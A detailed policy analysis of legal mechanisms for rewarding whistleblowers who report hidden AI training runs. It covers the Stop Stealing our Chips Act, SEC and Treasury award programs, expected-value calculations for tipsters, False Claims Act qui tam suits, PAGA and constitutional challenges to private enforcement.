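The SEC can pay for a tip about a hidden training run only if the company also deceived its investors. Congress or a state would need to create a new program to reward tips about the run itself. The closest model is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill aimed at the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China, which the Senate passed on May 20, 2026. It would pay people who report export control violations to the Commerce Department.

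The bill's procedures would be fairly easy to copy, but making the awards large enough would be harder, because each award is a share of a fine and the fines for hiding a training run are small.

### How the chip bill would work

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* takes its basic design from the SEC's program. Anyone whose original information leads to a fine could receive an award, and the awards would total 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The Secretary of Commerce would set the percentage according to how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. People who submit a report together would split the award equally.

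Tipsters could stay anonymous with or without a lawyer, whereas the SEC insists on one. Commerce could still ask for a name before paying. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible, and if so would have to open a formal investigation. It would also have to update the tipster at least every 90 days. (The sponsor's press release, the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, gives 30 days, but the Senate voted for 90.)

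People who are not American citizens could also claim awards under the bill. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers this important because most export violations happen abroad. In March 2025, for example, Singapore arrested three people in a case involving $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip. Allowing non-citizens to claim awards would suit training runs too, since many American AI engineers are on visas and some large clusters are in other countries. The bill excludes federal employees who report violations as part of their jobs and people on the government's sanctions and export blacklists.

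The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as Representative Kean of New Jersey originally introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, offers awards only when the fine exceeds $1 million. The Senate's version drops that minimum but makes awards optional by changing "shall pay" to "may pay". If a tip led to an $800,000 fine, the tipster could get up to $240,000 under the Senate's text and nothing under Kean's. If it led to a $50 million fine, Kean's text would guarantee at least $5 million, while the Senate's would let Commerce pay nothing. For someone deciding whether to risk their career, the guarantee is probably worth more than the chance of an award in a small case.

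The Senate's text also has the flaw that lost Paul Somers his case against Digital Realty. It forbids an employer to punish a "whistleblower" for reporting a violation to the employer, but defines a whistleblower as somebody who has given information to Commerce. A court following the Supreme Court's decision in that case would probably not protect an engineer who had told only a manager. Kean's version explicitly protects people who report only inside the company and, unlike the Senate's, forbids employers to impede anyone from contacting Commerce.

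The U.S. Senate's *SA 5445* (2026), the amendment that supplied the bill's final wording, would create an Export Compliance Accountability Fund to receive fines from cases that began with a tip or depended on one. Commerce could spend the money on awards and on running the program, and on other export enforcement once it had paid all outstanding awards. At the end of each year, any money Commerce did not expect to owe whistleblowers would go to the Treasury. Kean's version would let the fund keep at least $100 million.

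### The bill's prospects

The Senate passed the bill unanimously, but the House has not voted on it. The House version left committee on April 22, 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Kean offered in June, would add the bill to the House's annual defense bill and keep the $1 million floor.

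Three other chip bills have a better chance of joining the defense bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, named them as the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China; the MATCH Act, which would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment; and the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track chips abroad. American Compass, a conservative think tank, joined two other groups in asking House leaders to keep all three in the final bill.

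On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed three chip bills. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described measures matching those three and quoted an advocate who put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65 percent. None of these reports mentions the whistleblower bill. Negotiators could still add it to the defense bill, but it had not become law by early December and will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress acts.

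### Whether it would cover training runs

The bill covers violations of one part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and of any regulation, order or license issued under that part. An award for exposing a false training-run report would therefore depend on the law that authorized the reporting rule, not on the agency that issued it. In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would also run the chip award program, proposed requiring quarterly reports. But the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, so an employee who exposed a false report under the proposed rule would not have qualified for a chip award.

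Adding the Defense Production Act to the bill would not help much. The Act's maximum fine for refusing to supply information the government has demanded is $10,000, so a 30 percent reward would be at most $3,000.

Export controls can apply to models as well as chips. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, required a license for many exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under that rule, if a company claimed that such a model took only 9 × 10^25 operations and sent the weights to a data center abroad without a license, an engineer who knew the true total could report an export violation. If the weights never left the country, there would be no export, and developers would have a good argument that Commerce cannot use export law to make them report purely domestic training.

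The bill would clearly cover a run on smuggled chips. A technician at a foreign data center might know both where the chips came from and what the customer was training. The bill would work well here because, as IAPS notes, fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. A $100 million chip deal could bring a fine of $200 million and awards of $20 million to $60 million. But the fine would be for the smuggling, and neither the fine nor the awards would depend on the size of the run.

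A 2026 research paper recommends a parallel reward program for people who report unauthorized training runs. Lawmakers would have to define "unauthorized" before the program could pay awards, because no American law requires permission to start a training run. If companies had a duty to declare their runs, the program could cover those they failed to declare. The rest of the design could follow the chip bill, except for the size of the awards.

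### What a tip about a hidden run is worth

Suppose a training engineer is deciding whether to report a hidden run and considers only the money. Let p be the chance that the tip leads to a paid award, r the engineer's share of the fine, F the fine, q the chance of retaliation and L the loss that retaliation would cause. Reporting is then worthwhile if

p × r × F > q × L

Suppose p is 0.3, r is 0.2, q is 0.5 and L is $2 million, which is about what news outlets estimated Kokotajlo's OpenAI equity was worth. The engineer's expected loss is then $1 million. Each dollar of the fine adds 6 cents to the engineer's expected reward, so the fine has to exceed about $17 million for the expected reward to outweigh the expected loss.

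SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so if California paid awards on the SEC's scale, each violation could bring the whistleblower $100,000 to $300,000. At a 20 percent share, the tip would have an expected value of $60,000, against the expected loss of $1 million. The Attorney General would have to win the maximum penalty for 17 violations before the engineer broke even. New York's fine for failing to file an identifying statement would support even smaller awards. At $1,000 a day, a company that trained for 116 days without filing one would owe $116,000, and an award could be no more than $34,800.

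The required fine depends heavily on the assumptions, which are only illustrative.

| Change to the starting assumptions | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| None | $16.7 million |
| The engineer gets 30 percent of the fine | $11.1 million |
| Anonymity halves the chance of retaliation | $8.3 million |
| A retaliation case recovers half the loss | $8.3 million |
| All three of these improvements together | $2.8 million |
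| The award arrives five years after the loss, discounted at 10 percent a year | $26.8 million |
| The chance of payment is 10 percent | $50 million |
| The chance of payment is 0.9 percent | $556 million |

Even with all three improvements, the fine would have to be nearly three times SB 53's maximum. The starting value of 0.3 for p is also generous. It could come from a 75 percent chance that the agency investigates, a 50 percent chance that it then wins a fine, and an 80 percent chance that it collects the money and credits the engineer. Those odds may be realistic for someone with the cluster's records and a clear violation to report. The 0.9 percent in the last row is roughly the success rate of tips to the SEC, including poor ones.

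The formula also treats losing $2 million as no worse than failing to gain $2 million, but most people would find the loss worse if the money were nearly everything they had. Economists often model this by assuming that equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. Suppose an engineer has $2.35 million, $2 million of it in shares that the company could cancel. Under that assumption, with the same p and q, the award would have to be about $20 million instead of $3.3 million. If the award were 20 percent of the fine, the fine would have to exceed $100 million.

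Many people report wrongdoing for no money, so these figures are not the minimum needed to get a report. Some engineers would report a dangerous model whatever the consequences for them. But Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that the size of a reward matters more for something like an undeclared run. A chance at $200,000 would probably persuade few people who earn more than twice that in a year to report one.

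### Ways to make the award large enough

The simplest remedy is a larger fine. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 chips would cost about $278 million over 116 days, so SB 53's maximum penalty is less than half a percent of the computing cost. Lawmakers could tie the fine to that cost, much as export law ties fines to the value of the transaction. A fine of 10 percent would be about $28 million, enough to pass the break-even point. The EU's AI Act goes further and allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the limit would be $150 million. The EU does not pay whistleblowers a share of the fine, but an American law could combine a similar fine with awards.

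Large fines would deter companies even if nobody claimed an award. They would also give a company more reason to hunt for the source of a tip and to fight the case for years, which would raise q and delay payment. Large fines would be unfair for honest mistakes, so a law would need a much lower maximum for a late or careless report than for deliberate concealment. A legislature that has just settled on $1 million may not agree to these changes.

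A guaranteed minimum award would not depend on the size of the fine. In the example, the minimum would have to be about $3.3 million to make up for the risk, so California would pay out more than three times what it could collect for one violation. IAPS argues that people are unlikely to stage export violations to earn awards, because the money comes only from penalties on the wrongdoer. A minimum larger than the fine would remove that safeguard. A company could hide a run it already planned, have a friendly employee report it, pay the $1 million fine and share the $3.3 million award. Large developers would be unlikely to risk their reputations for that, but a smaller one might. The law would need to bar awards to anyone who planned the violation and treat secret profit-sharing as fraud.

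Lawmakers could also pay awards from appropriations, the money a legislature sets aside each year. The chip bill's fund gets money only from fines, so a similar fund for training runs could stay nearly empty. A $1 million fine would leave $700,000 or more for running the program after the awards, and it would take 100 such fines to reach the $100 million reserve in Kean's version. Even the export program could collect little in some years. According to IAPS, annual export penalties since fiscal 2011 have ranged from $2.4 million to over $1 billion, with a median of $29 million.

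Appropriated money would be steady only if legislators kept voting for it, and an engineer who reports this year may wait five years to be paid. Setting aside several years' worth at once would help. IAPS worries that an agency able to spend fines on its general enforcement work may pursue unjust penalties to raise revenue, and funding awards from appropriations would reduce that incentive. IAPS recommended limiting the chip fund to awards and core program costs, but the Senate's text still allows other enforcement spending after awards are paid.

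The last possibility is to pay for outcomes other than fines, which a program can easily fail to do. The chip bill, for example, offers rewards for information that leads to the forfeiture of property, but calculates every award as a share of a fine. Someone whose tip let agents seize a shipment of chips might get nothing if no fine followed.

A regulator of training runs mainly wants to know that a run exists. It could pay a fixed sum once it has confirmed an undeclared run, whether or not it sues. If there is a 75 percent chance that it investigates and an 80 percent chance that it then confirms the run, p doubles to 0.6 and the necessary award falls to about $1.7 million. The payment would also come sooner. One precedent outside financial regulation is the State Department's Rewards for Justice program, which has paid for information about terrorism since 1984 without needing a fine.

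Two $1.7 million awards a year would cost less than 2 percent of the Bureau of Industry and Security's $191 million budget for fiscal 2025. A fixed award on confirmation, paid from appropriations, plus a percentage of any large fine, looks like the best of these designs. It is also the furthest from the SEC's program, so the evidence that percentage awards reduce accounting fraud supports it only indirectly.

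Lawmakers could also reduce the engineer's loss, L. If a fund quickly replaced three quarters of the money lost to retaliation, L would fall to $500,000 and the break-even fine to about $4.2 million. That might encourage more reporting than a larger award would, given Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's results on unemployment benefits.

### The Treasury's program

The federal government already runs one reward program relevant to AI and export law. In 2020, Congress authorized the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) to pay for tips about money laundering, and in 2022 it added tips about sanctions violations. IAPS reports that Commerce has encouraged people to send tips about export violations to FinCEN, because smugglers often launder money or evade sanctions.

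FinCEN's program has gaps even for chips. The Treasury or the Justice Department has to bring the case, so a civil penalty from Commerce alone doesn't count, and neither do export violations without a clear connection to laundering or sanctions. The program might cover a foreign company that rented chips through shell companies for a sanctioned customer, but an American company that trains a secret model on its own cluster and pays its own bills would normally fall far outside it.

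The Treasury's whistleblower program could come to cover some unreported training runs. It already covers violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most sanctions. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed using powers under that Act to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large AI models. The rule has not taken effect. If some version of it does, and the Justice Department wins more than $1 million from a provider that hid such a customer, a technician at the provider who reported the violation might have a claim to an award. No comparable award exists for reporting an American developer's own training runs.

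The Treasury program's history also shows the drawback of making awards discretionary. Congress first set a maximum award of 30 percent but no minimum, and made payment depend on appropriations. Whistleblowers' lawyers complained that they could not tell clients what a tip might be worth. In 2022 Congress added the 10 percent minimum and a dedicated fund.

| | SEC | Treasury | Chip bill, Senate text | Chip bill, House version |
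|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Passed the Senate | No vote by the full House |
| Smallest case that pays | Over $1 million | Over $1 million | No minimum | Over $1 million |
| Award | 10 to 30 percent, required | 10 to 30 percent, required | 10 to 30 percent, optional | 10 to 30 percent, required |
| Compliance staff | Mostly barred, with exceptions | Not barred by the statute | Barred, with exceptions | Barred, with exceptions |
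| Protection for telling only a manager | Not under Dodd-Frank | Yes, for most workers | Doubtful | Yes |

Even if Congress extended the SEC and Treasury whistleblower programs to state law, neither could pay an award on a single SB 53 penalty, because both require sanctions of more than $1 million and SB 53 caps each penalty at $1 million.

### Whether compliance staff should qualify

The chip bill bars awards for information that people learn through certain roles. These roles include officers and directors who handle a company's internal process for legal violations, employees of an entity that does its compliance work or internal audits, and accountants working on audits that securities law requires. The exceptions, which are much like the SEC's, cover obstruction, serious financial harm and reports made inside the company at least 120 days earlier.

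The wording is looser than the SEC's rule, which depends on whether compliance is an employee's principal duty. A large AI company does its own compliance work, so it could argue that every member of its staff is an "employee of an entity that conducts compliance". A court would probably reject that reading, since hardly any employee could then claim an award, but the argument could still deter an engineer with a strong case.

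The bar would be especially damaging for training runs. Once a reporting duty exists, the analyst who adds up the operations and prepares the report is doing compliance work, and is also the person most likely to know both the true total and the number the company reported.

The SEC's reason for excluding such people applies here too. Suppose the analyst notices before the deadline that the draft report omits a run. Correcting the draft would satisfy the law, but nobody would get an award. If the analyst instead says nothing, files the report and then reports the omission to the agency, the award could be worth millions.

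The statute behind the Treasury's program, by contrast, covers people who report a violation "as part of the job duties" of their position, so a bank's compliance officer can qualify. Congress evidently thought banks' compliance staff were too valuable as witnesses to exclude.

A training-run law could avoid both problems by requiring the analyst to first tell a senior lawyer in writing that the draft was wrong, and by allowing an award only if the company then filed the false report or missed the deadline. The company would have a chance to fix the mistake, and the analyst would gain nothing by keeping quiet. The analyst would wait until the deadline instead of a fixed 120 days. The law could waive the warning requirement when the analyst reasonably believed that senior management had ordered the omission.

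The financial harm exception would also need to change. Lawmakers wrote it for fraud, but an unreported training run may not cost investors any money. Danger to public safety would be a better reason to let compliance staff report immediately.

The 60-day review needs the same kind of adjustment. If an engineer reports a 116-day run on day 30, Commerce would have until day 90 to decide whether the tip is credible, which could leave only 26 days to investigate before the run ends. If an engineer reports a 58-day run on day 10, the decision could come 12 days after the run ends. Two weeks would be a reasonable limit for this first decision, because the agency can check a chip count and a pair of dates with a short calculation.

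### Leaks and arguments over counting

An award could tempt people to take more information than the agency needs. An engineer hoping for $3 million may copy a whole directory of logs, or even the model's weights, to make the case look stronger. The chip bill denies awards for information obtained by committing a crime, but as written, its exceptions apply to this rule too, so someone who broke into a server could qualify by telling a supervisor and waiting 120 days. IAPS suspects this is too broad and suggests limiting the exceptions to people in compliance roles. A training-run law should do the same and state that submitting weights or code does not increase an award.

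Under the Senate's text, information qualifies for an award only if Commerce does not already know it "from any other source". An engineer who gave the story to a newspaper first might lose the award, which gives engineers a sensible reason to go to the agency first. But if an engineer told a manager and the company then confessed, Commerce would have learned of the violation from another source and could also refuse to pay. Kean's version makes an exception when the whistleblower was the original source, and the SEC gives whistleblowers credit in this situation. For training runs, the law could keep the exception for people who reported internally and drop it for those who went to the press.

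Paying for tips could also turn technical disagreements into claims for money. Suppose a company counts 8 × 10^25 operations and files nothing, while one of its engineers adds 3 × 10^25 for the computation that generated training data and gets 1.1 × 10^26. If the engineer loses the argument at work, they could raise it again through a bounty program for the chance of a reward. The company might respond by denying its engineers access to the numbers, leaving fewer people able to spot deliberate underreporting.

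Clear counting rules would remove many of these disputes. A regulator could specify the number format, list what to include in the total, and require companies to describe their method in each report. A company that openly used the wrong method would have to correct its total, while hiding a stage of training would be a violation that qualifies a tipster for an award.

The law could also limit awards to cases where the gap is too large for an honest difference in counting to explain. Because the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit operations can change a total by a factor of two, awards might start at twice the threshold. The engineer with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would get nothing, while someone who exposed an undeclared run of 2.5 × 10^26 would qualify, since half of that is still above the threshold. The drawback is that companies would learn they could understate a run slightly without giving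 anyone a financial reason to report it. The regulator could still investigate small discrepancies and fine companies for them, and the awards would go to people who exposed the runs it most needs to know about.

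## Private lawsuits on the government's behalf

An agency reward program pays only if the agency acts on the tip. In a qui tam lawsuit, a private person sues in the government's name and keeps part of the money recovered, even if the government takes no part in the case. The main American law allowing these lawsuits is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to catch contractors who cheated the Union army. The Act covers an AI company that lies to get federal money, but probably not one that only hides a training run.

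### How a False Claims Act case works

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or uses a false record to support one, owes the government three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. Recklessness about the truth counts as knowledge. The U.S. Code's *False Claims Act* (2020) sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 before inflation adjustments, which have raised it to roughly $14,000 to $29,000. A company that tells investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, and cooperates fully, may owe only double the losses.

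The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* sets out the steps for the private plaintiff, called a relator:

1. The relator files a complaint under seal, which means that the court keeps it secret even from the defendant. The Justice Department gets a copy, along with nearly all the relator's important evidence.
2. The department has 60 days to investigate and can ask the court for more time. It often takes more than a year.
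3. The department either joins the case and takes charge of it, or declines, in which case the relator may continue alone.
4. If the case succeeds, the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the department joined and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. The defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees.

Only the first relator can sue over a given set of facts, which gives insiders a reason to hurry. A finance manager who comes forward a month after an engineer usually gets nothing, whereas the SEC could pay them both. Courts generally dismiss a suit that repeats allegations already in the news, unless the relator was an original source. They can also reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and order one who sues frivolously to pay the defendant's legal fees.

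Relators usually lose their anonymity when the court unseals the complaint. The Act forbids employers to retaliate against employees, contractors and agents, and offers double back pay, but it protects only efforts to stop false claims. Brook Jackson reported problems at Ventavia, a company running sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Ventavia fired her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. The trial court found that she had not adequately alleged either a protected activity or her employer's knowledge of one, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claim (Willett 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*). An engineer who objects to a false compute figure would therefore be wise to put in writing that the company is using it to get federal money.

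The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reported a record total for the year ending in September 2025. More than $5.3 billion of it came from qui tam cases, and over $5.7 billion involved health care. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits, also a record, and the government opened 401 investigations of its own. But The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments under appeal, such as $1.6 billion against the drug maker Janssen. Without that case, the total falls to about $5.2 billion and the qui tam share to about $3.7 billion.

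### Whether larger payouts bring better cases

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. When the incentives grew, whistleblowers filed more suits and the Justice Department spent longer investigating them. The department also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlement. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen. The department's decisions to join are better evidence than the settlements, because its lawyers have little reason to take on bad cases, whereas a ruling that favors whistleblowers may also frighten companies into settling.

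Jetson Leder-Luis measured the deterrent effect of whistleblower suits in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023). For several successful suits over Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, he compared spending on the type of treatment at issue with spending on a combination of other treatments whose costs had previously followed a similar path. He estimated that settlements worth $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion, because providers stopped billing for the treatments at issue.

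The tenfold return that Leder-Luis estimates comes from successful cases, so it is not a good guide to the average suit. Medicare also pays a huge number of providers, so one settlement can warn thousands of them. The first suit over training-run reporting would warn all the companies that train frontier models, but there are only a handful of them, so there would be far fewer violations to prevent.

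### A false compute figure in a federal contract

Suppose an agency agrees to pay a developer $40 million, in eight equal invoices, for access to its models. The contract requires the developer to list every model it has trained with more than 10^26 operations and to confirm with each invoice that the list is complete. The developer leaves out a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, and one of its training engineers sues.

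The engineer must first show that the omission was material. Under *31 U.S.C. §§ 3729-3733*, a falsehood is material if it has a "natural tendency to influence" payment. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If the government pays in full while knowing that a contractor has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. So the engineer's case would be weak if the agency wanted the model only to translate documents and officials had knowingly accepted an earlier gap in the list. It would be much stronger if the agency had chosen this developer over a rival because of the list. Courts can then treat every invoice under the contract as false, even an accurate one, because the developer won the contract by lying.

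The engineer must also show that the developer knew the list was false. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Court held that this depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on whether a lawyer could later find a reasonable excuse. A company might defend its figure by pointing to the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit operations, but under this test an insider with a message in which managers admit that the run belongs on the list can defeat that defense.

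The amount at stake depends on the government's loss. If the court finds that the contract was worth $10 million less than the agency paid, triple damages are $30 million, and eight penalties of $20,000 add $160,000. The engineer would receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the Justice Department joined, or $7.5 million to $9 million if it didn't. All of these amounts exceed the $3.3 million that the engineer in the earlier example needed to offset the risk of retaliation. But if the court decides the agency got the service it paid for and lost nothing, only the $160,000 in penalties remains, and the engineer would receive at most $48,000.

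The government could therefore bring some hidden training runs under the Act without a new statute, by adding a disclosure clause to its AI contracts. A company could refuse such a contract, and an agency would have to show that the disclosure mattered to it. The voluntary White House Accord would not be enough by itself, because a company that breaks it has not asked for federal money.

### A broken duty with no contract

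Suppose Congress restores a duty to report large runs, and a developer with no federal contract ignores it. The developer has claimed no money from the government, so the engineer would have to sue under a different part of the Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly avoids an "obligation" to pay it. Lawyers call this a reverse false claim. The engineer would argue that by hiding the run, the developer avoided the fine for not reporting it.

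A law firm, Kasowitz Benson Torres, tried almost exactly this argument against four chemical manufacturers. Jones Day's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Novel Theory of Reverse False Claims Liability* (2019) explains that the firm, itself the relator, accused them of not telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about health risks that the law required them to report. The firm argued that they had thereby avoided civil penalties and that the unreported information was government property. A federal appeals court rejected both theories in July 2019. According to JD Supra, nobody disputed that the EPA had never assessed any penalties, and the court would not let the firm use the Act to take over the agency's role.

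The statute defines an obligation as "an established duty, whether or not fixed". The amount can be uncertain, but the duty to pay must already exist. A driver who speeds without being caught has broken the law but does not owe a fine. Similarly, a developer that hides a training run faces only the possibility of a penalty until an agency decides to pursue the case, finds a violation and sets an amount. Customs duties are different because an importer owes them as soon as the goods arrive, so lying about where the goods came from avoids an obligation.

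Lawmakers could use this distinction by including a fee in the reporting law, for example $10,000 for every 10^24 operations in a run above the threshold. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost $2 million in fees. A developer that hid the run would owe the government that money, and triple damages would come to $6 million. The existing Act would probably apply without amendment.

The federal Act does not cover money owed to a state, so it does not apply to the penalties in SB 53. California and New York have their own false claims laws, but a relator there would probably face the same objection. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file an identifying statement looks more definite, though a company could still argue that it owes nothing until the state imposes the fine.

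### What a law written for training runs would need

Without a fee on training runs, a qui tam law would need a fixed penalty, because a hidden run would cost the government no money, leaving a court no damages to triple. At $100,000 a day, the penalty for a 116-day run would be $11.6 million, and a relator who sued without the government joining the case would receive $2.9 million to $3.5 million. That is close to the $3.3 million in the earlier example. The whole penalty is about 4 percent of the estimated cost of the computing, but a much larger one would invite a constitutional challenge. Janssen is arguing that its False Claims Act penalties violate the ban on excessive fines, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

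How a law counts violations matters as much as the size of the fine. An old patent law let anyone sue a company that put a false patent notice on a product and keep half of a fine of up to $500 per offense. In December 2009, a federal appeals court ruled that each article counted as a separate offense. Hundreds of suits followed, many by people with no connection to the companies. One patent lawyer sued over more than 21 billion cup lids marked with expired patent numbers. The government's half of the maximum fine would have been about $5.4 trillion. The court found no intent to deceive, and Congress ended these bounty suits in 2011. For training runs, a daily penalty with a maximum would be safer than a penalty for each job, chip or model copy.

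The law should also let the government dismiss a suit. In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Justice Department can join a False Claims Act case late and end it over the relator's objection, and that judges should refuse only in exceptional cases. Jackson lost the rest of her case this way. She alleged that Pfizer had won its vaccine contract with fraudulent trial data. The department first declined to join, then joined to dismiss the suit, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents. Willett and two colleagues unanimously approved the dismissal in November 2026. A government might similarly need to stop a suit over a training run if, for example, the trial would expose a classified project. But the same power would let officials protect a company they favored.

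The False Claims Act's seal is meant to be temporary, but a complaint about a hidden training run might describe the cluster's location and security, which would stay sensitive after the seal ends. A court could keep those details in a permanently sealed annex that only the judge, the government and the lawyers on each side could read. The public complaint would give the dates and the total number of operations. There would also need to be limits on what the relator's lawyers could demand from the defendant, since a competitor could otherwise pay for a lawsuit to see the company's logs.

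### Labor suits in California and citizen suits over pollution

California already lets workers sue on the state's behalf under its Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) of 2004. A worker whose employer has broken the state's Labor Code notifies a state agency and can sue for civil penalties if the agency doesn't take up the case within about two months. The default penalty is $100 per worker for each pay period.

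Businesses complained for years that lawyers used PAGA to extract settlements over trivial mistakes on pay slips, and they put a repeal measure on the November 2024 ballot. They withdrew it after the legislature agreed to a reform that summer. Workers can now generally sue only over violations they suffered themselves. An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a complaint owes at most 15 percent of the penalty, and one that takes those steps within 60 days afterward owes at most 30 percent. In exchange, the workers' share of penalties rose from 25 to 35 percent.

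PAGA would help AI insiders somewhat, because SB 53's whistleblower chapter is part of the Labor Code. If a frontier developer kept 50 safety evaluators under an unlawful gag clause for a year of 26 pay periods, the penalties might total $130,000. The workers' 35 percent share would be $45,500, or $910 each. PAGA does not cover breaches of SB 53's reporting rules, which are in the Business and Professions Code.

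Environmental laws also allow "citizen suits". Under the Clean Water Act, people whose interests suffer from pollution can sue after giving 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the EPA. Any penalties go to the Treasury, though the court can make the polluter pay the plaintiffs' legal fees. These suits work fairly well because polluters must measure and publish their discharges, so a local group can often prove a violation with the company's own numbers. Training runs have no comparable public record.

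The Supreme Court has also limited citizen suits over missing reports. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a steel company had failed for years to file required reports on hazardous chemicals, and filed them only after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue. The Court held that the group could not sue, because penalties paid to the Treasury would not repair any harm it had suffered. An AI company could likewise avoid a citizen suit by reporting its training run within the 60-day notice period. A relator avoids this problem because part of the penalty belongs to the relator.

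| | False Claims Act | PAGA | Clean Water Act citizen suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Almost anyone with evidence | A worker who suffered the violation | Anyone the pollution harms |
| Plaintiff's reward | 15 to 30 percent | A part of the workers' 35 percent | None, beyond legal fees |
| Advance warning to the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government's first move | Joins or declines | Investigates or leaves it to the worker | Can block the suit by prosecuting |

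The False Claims Act is the best model on notice to the defendant, because a company hiding a run should get no advance warning. PAGA has the better rule on who can sue, because it keeps out strangers looking for a windfall.

### The constitutional dispute

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has a personal stake in it. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that relators have such a stake even though the fraud did not harm them. It reasoned that the government has in effect assigned them part of its claim, much as a lender can sell a debt. The Court also relied on the long history of such suits in England and the early United States.

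A suit over a hidden training run would be harder, because the government's only injury would be that somebody broke its law. The Supreme Court mentioned that kind of injury in *Stevens*, but the case also involved money. In 2010, a federal appeals court accepted that a violation of the law was enough of an injury in a case about false patent notices, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

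The Court expressly left open whether qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution. Opponents make three arguments. The Vesting Clause gives all executive power to the President, so Congress cannot give some of it to a private plaintiff. The Take Care Clause makes the President responsible for enforcing the law, which the President cannot do without control over the people who sue. The Appointments Clause requires the President, a court or a department head to appoint officers of the United States, and nobody appoints a relator. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly group, also objects that relators are unaccountable and pursue bounties, not the public interest (*United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products*, 2025, a summary of the group's brief in that case).

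Defenders of qui tam suits usually reply that the government keeps enough control over them. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have rejected the Take Care argument for that reason, and the Appointments argument because relators hold no office. The first Congress also passed several qui tam laws, which supports the view that such suits are constitutional.

Justice Clarence Thomas encouraged opponents of qui tam in his *Polansky* dissent, where he wrote that there are "substantial arguments" that it conflicts with Article II. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the Court should consider the question in a suitable case. In September 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida became the first judge to strike down the modern Act's qui tam provisions on Appointments Clause grounds. In that case, Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her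 employer of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes. The judge concluded that Zafirov had "appointed herself", as quoted by Crowell & Moring.

An appeals court reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, Branch (2026) explains that an officer must hold a continuing position, and a relator's job ends with the case. The opinion compares relators to a surgeon the government paid per examination in the 1870s to check pension applicants, whom the Supreme Court did not consider an officer. The appeals court did not decide whether relators exercise significant government authority, and it sent the other two arguments back to the trial court.

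It is still unsettled whether the False Claims Act's provisions for private lawsuits are constitutional, though every federal appeals court that has ruled on the question has upheld them. The Supreme Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists two more challenges before appeals courts: Janssen's, which the court has sent to mediation, and a Texas medical practice's. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that two judges on the court hearing the Texas case have shown interest in reconsidering that court's precedent. The Justice Department has defended the Act in both the Texas case and Zafirov's, even though the President generally takes a broad view of executive power.

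The remaining objections, as the law firm Frier Levitt describes them, apply best to cases the government has declined, where the relator alone controls the litigation and a judgment can bind the United States. Private suits also do the most to make up for an inactive agency in these cases. Giving the government a strong right to dismiss private suits would make a new federal law on training runs easier to defend in court, but less useful when officials don't want to enforce it.

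### Why a state law is safer

A state qui tam law for training runs, enforced in state court, would avoid these objections. Article II concerns the President's powers and does not limit who may enforce state laws. Article III's requirement of a personal stake binds only federal courts. A state's own constitution could still be an obstacle, but in 2022 a California appeals court rejected a claim that PAGA violates the state's separation of powers.

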